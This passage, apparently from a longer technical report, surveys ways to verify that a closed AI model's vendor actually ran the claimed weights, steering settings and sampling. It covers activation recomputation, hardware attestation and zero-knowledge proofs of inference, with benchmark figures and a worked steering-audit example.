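NDIF hosts no closed models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues think companies could adopt the system without giving up their weights, and encourage them to do so. A company that adopted it would have to restrict what the code can return, because NNsight normally lets users work with weights as well as activations. Researchers would then choose the direction and strength of steering themselves, but they would have to trust that the company's server had followed their instructions.

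### Recomputing a sample

Someone who has the model's weights can check a vendor by repeating part of its work. The vendor saves a compact record of the model's activations with each reply. The checker picks some replies, runs the model over them and compares the activations with the vendor's record. This is faster than generating the replies because the checker already has the whole text and can process all its tokens at once. The comparison has to allow for small differences, because machines can round numbers differently even when the vendor is honest.

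*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) keeps only the 128 largest activations from the model's last layer, once every 32 tokens. Computers store a number as a string of digits and a power of two, and rounding rarely changes the power for a large number. The checker therefore counts how many of the 128 powers differ and, where they match, measures how far apart the digits are.

| Comparison | Powers that differed, out of 128 |
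|---|---|
| Same model on different chips or software | At most 28 |
| Limit for passing | 38 |
| Same model with an altered prompt | At least 67 |
| Different model | At least 125 |

The records take up 258 bytes per 32 tokens, and making them adds 0.26 milliseconds per token. Ong and colleagues report no false positives or false negatives. They chose the limits after examining the errors on these same comparisons, so the perfect score somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, but the gap between 28 and 67 is wide. They expect slight extra training and small prompt changes to be much harder to detect.

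A vendor can also defeat the method by generating a reply with a cheap model and then running the advertised model over the finished text. The record will be genuine even though another model wrote the words, which is a serious gap for researchers studying what a model says.

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, close it by checking how the software picked each token. Many servers add a random number to each token's score and take the highest total. If the vendor and the checker use the same seed, they get the same random numbers and should nearly always pick the same token. When they don't, the checker measures the gap:

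$$\delta = \max_i\,(z_i + T g_i) - (z_t + T g_t)$$

Here *z* is a token's score, *g* is its random number, *T* is the temperature and *t* is the token the vendor returned. Suppose "tea" scores 2.0 and "coffee" 1.5, their random numbers are 0.1 and 0.9, and the temperature is 1. The totals are 2.1 and 2.4, so an honest vendor returns "coffee" and the gap is zero. If the vendor returns "tea", the gap is 2.4 − 2.1 = 0.3. Rounding can change the choice only when two totals are almost equal, so large gaps are suspicious.

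More than 98% of tokens matched between honest machines. Averaged over 300 tokens, the gaps distinguished a model rounded to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.999 at false-alarm rates below 1%. A second version, which compares compressed activations, did as well with only two tokens. However, like Ong and colleagues' method, it does not check who wrote the text.

When the honest machines used different chips, the results for a Qwen model were weaker, and the basic score could not reliably detect a change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. One common program for running models differed so much from the others that Karvonen and colleagues left it out of the main analysis. As with the tests on returned text, someone has to decide which differences to treat as honest.

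Vendors could avoid this problem by making the calculation exactly repeatable. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a service that does this, so a checker only needs to test whether two results are identical. This requires the vendor and the checker to use the same carefully controlled software and hardware.

All these checks require the model's weights. For a closed model, the checker would have to be an embedded evaluator or someone else the vendor trusts, and the public would have to trust that person too. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes a partial workaround. The vendor commits to all the model's activations, then reveals those along a sampled path through the model, together with the weights that connect them. On Llama 2 7B, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds and the check took 12.44 milliseconds. The checker needs no copy of the model,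 but the check can miss errors outside the sampled path, and each check reveals a few weights.

### Trusted hardware

Some recent chips can run a program in a protected area that the machine's owner cannot read or alter. Hardware attestation is a signed statement from the chip about what is running there. Cai and colleagues explain how to build a language model service on this:

1. The vendor starts a protected virtual machine. The main processor encrypts its memory, and a protected connection extends it to the graphics chip that runs the model.
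2. As the machine starts, the processor calculates a hash, or short digital fingerprint, of the core system software. That software then checks everything on the disk, including the program that serves the model.
3. The serving program checks the hash of the weights and creates a cryptographic key that never leaves the protected area.
4. The chip signs a report of these measurements. The user checks the signature, compares the measurements with those of the published program, and uses the key to connect.

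The vendor can keep the weights secret. The user learns that a model name always refers to weights with the same hash, so a silent update would show up immediately.

Cai and colleagues measured how much protection slowed Llama 3 8B on one Nvidia H100 chip. It reduced tokens per second by 15% for a single request and by 3% when the server handled 64 requests at once. The first token arrived 9% to 16% later. The strongest closed models run across many chips, where the slowdown could be different.

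The serving program has to be public, because a hash identifies a program without showing what it does. A vendor could sign a valid report for a program that returns zero for any feature the vendor wants to hide. If the vendor wants to keep its code secret, an outside auditor could read it and publish the hash, but users would then have to trust that auditor.

Users also have to trust the chip's manufacturer, as both Cai and colleagues and Godinot and colleagues point out. Physical access is another concern, since the vendor being checked usually owns or rents the machines. *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a blog post by the company noze, quotes Nvidia's paper on the H100 as excluding "Sophisticated Physical attacks" from its protection. Hardware attestation therefore protects well against careless vendors and ordinary cheating, but less well against a company willing to tamper with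 its own chips.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust the hardware. The vendor first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the weights without revealing them. With each reply it can then prove that

$$y = F(W, x, r)$$

where *W* is the committed weights, *x* the prompt, *r* the random seed, *F* the model's calculation and *y* the reply. The proof is zero-knowledge if it reveals nothing else about the weights.

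The checker avoids repeating the calculation by testing random combinations of the results. Suppose a server has to multiply the input (5, 6) by a small table of weights with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4). The correct answer is (17, 39). The checker picks two secret random numbers, say 2 and 7, and uses them to combine the rows in advance, giving 2 × (1, 2) + 7 × (3, 4) = (23, 32). It then applies this combined row to the input to get 23 × 5 + 32 × 6 = 307. Combining the two numbers in the server's answer the same way should give the same total, and the correct answer does, since 2 × 17 + 7 × 39 = 307. A false answer of (18, 39) gives 309. To cheat, the server would need errors that cancel out in this total, which is hard to do without knowing the 2 and the 7.

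This check saves a lot of computation for real models, whose tables have thousands of rows. Full proof systems apply the same idea to every step of the calculation. They derive the random numbers from a hash of what the vendor has already committed to, so the vendor cannot choose errors that would pass the check.

Proofs of inference have become much faster, and Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests using them to expose routing services that secretly substitute another model. Anthropic's FlashProve, released in November 2026, handles Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400.7 billion parameters, which appears to be the largest model covered so far. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) covers smaller models but proves whole replies.

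| System | Model | Time to prove | What the proof covers | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2 7B | 388 seconds | One run of the model | Yes |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 59 seconds | One token after a 1,024-token prompt | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 93 seconds | A sequence of 4,096 tokens | No |

Generating a proof with FlashProve still costs 70 to 95 times as much as running the model, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). With Sable, it costs 41 to 50 times as much, or 6.4 cents per proof at public prices. Checking a Sable proof takes 19 seconds on one processor core, compared with about 21 seconds for FlashProve.

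FlashProve and Sable leave different gaps. By default, a FlashProve proof covers a single token, the most probable one after the given text. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but by a looser standard. According to Solberg, FlashProve does not check random sampling, and it accepts a reply that the vendor has cut short. Sable checks sampling and where the reply ends. But its proofs leak information, and about 20,000 of them would expose a closed model's weights, so it suits open-weight models.

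FlashProve and Sable also prove the computation of a slightly different model from the usual one. A proof needs exact arithmetic, so they replace the model's ordinary rounded numbers with integers. The most probable next token differs from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% to 9.4% of positions for FlashProve, and at 13.7% for Sable on Qwen2.5-32B. Anyone applying an SAE trained on the ordinary model would have to check that its features behave the same way in the integer version.

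*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to produce proofs for ordinary serving instead, including random sampling. A proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of chip time. Song has not yet completed the argument that this version hides the weights.

*Maverick* (2026), which shares its name with the Llama model, uses fewer computing resources by dropping the general proof. Instead, the user's own computer checks the server's multiplications as they arrive. For Llama 4, that computer stores 3.3 gigabytes of data rather than about 400 gigabytes of weights, and the server does no extra work. But the check convinces only the user, because a third party cannot verify the result later.

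### One steered reply from a closed model

Suppose a vendor reports that steering its closed model along feature 4127, labelled "deception", changes the model's answer to "Are you conscious?" from yes to no. The vendor says it added a vector of length 8 in the feature's direction at layer 40. A researcher who doubts this needs to confirm which weights, direction and strength the vendor used, and that the model gave the reported reply. The next table assumes the vendor cooperates fully with each method.

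| | Shared infrastructure | Recomputation by a trusted checker | Hardware attestation | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | No | Yes, allowing for rounding | Yes, by their hash | Yes, for the integer version |
| Feature direction | Researcher supplies it, but cannot confirm its use | Yes, if the checker receives it | Yes, if the measurements include the SAE | Only with an extended proof |
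| Steering strength | Researcher sets it, but cannot confirm its use | Yes, allowing for rounding | Yes, if the public program applies it | Only with an extended proof |
| Output | No | Yes, with the random seed | Yes, over the protected connection | Yes, if the proof covers every token |
| Truth of the label | No | No | No | No |
| Same model as the public's | No | Only if the checks cover the public service | Only if the public service has it too | Only if public replies have it too |

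Recomputation could work today. An embedded evaluator with access to the weights would repeat the steered run and compare its activations after layer 40 with the recorded ones. Repeating the run at strengths of 7 and 9 would show how precisely the true strength can be determined from the record. Outsiders could not repeat the comparison, so the evaluator would have to vouch for the result.

Hardware attestation would require the vendor to add the steering code to the public program and include the SAE in the measurements. The researcher would send the feature number and strength with the prompt, and the signed report would identify the program and files that produced the reply. Attestation seems the most practical choice for routine research because it covers every reply with modest overhead.

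FlashProve and Sable prove ordinary inference, so a vendor would have to extend either one to include steering. The extra arithmetic is small. Steering the same way at every token means adding a fixed list of numbers to the output of layer 40, and the vendor could commit to that list along with the weights. Rules that depend on the activation, such as holding a feature at ten times its maximum, need more work.

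The vendor should also commit to the whole dictionary of features before the experiment. Otherwise it could try thousands of directions, pick one that gives the answer it wants, call it feature 4127 and supply a valid proof. Hiding the researcher's queries, as in the audits of classifiers, would not help much because the vendor needs to know the direction and strength to steer the model.

### Labels and the public service

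A proof that a vendor calculated a feature's activations correctly can't show that the feature represents what its label says. For example, a vendor could prove that every activation of a feature labeled "references to coffee" is correct, even if the feature also fires on the word "coffin".

Verified values make tests of the label more convincing. Researchers could look for passages about honesty that activate the feature, and steer with equal strength along other active features for comparison, without worrying that the vendor had invented the results.

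The last row of the table matters because a vendor could pass every check on a model it keeps for researchers and serve something else to the public. Matching weights would not rule this out, because a hash of the original weights file would reveal only changes to the weights, which are one of the methods Anthropic listed for its hidden limits on Claude Fable 5. The attestation would expose an altered prompt or vectors added to the activations only if it also covered the serving program and the instructions it adds.

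A proof of ordinary inference would fail if the vendor had added vectors to the activations. It would reveal an altered prompt only if the vendor had to disclose the full prompt, which commercial systems may not require. Song's system, for example, lets the vendor keep its own instructions secret.

Hardware attestation could let the public service provide evidence for every reply. Proving every reply would be too expensive, so the vendor would commit to all its replies and then prove a random sample chosen afterwards. The sample would need about 10,000 replies to have a 95% chance of catching a change as rare as the Fable 5 limits, which affected 0.03% of traffic. Proving that many replies would cost $640 at Sable's price, though proofs for a model as large as Fable 5 would cost more.
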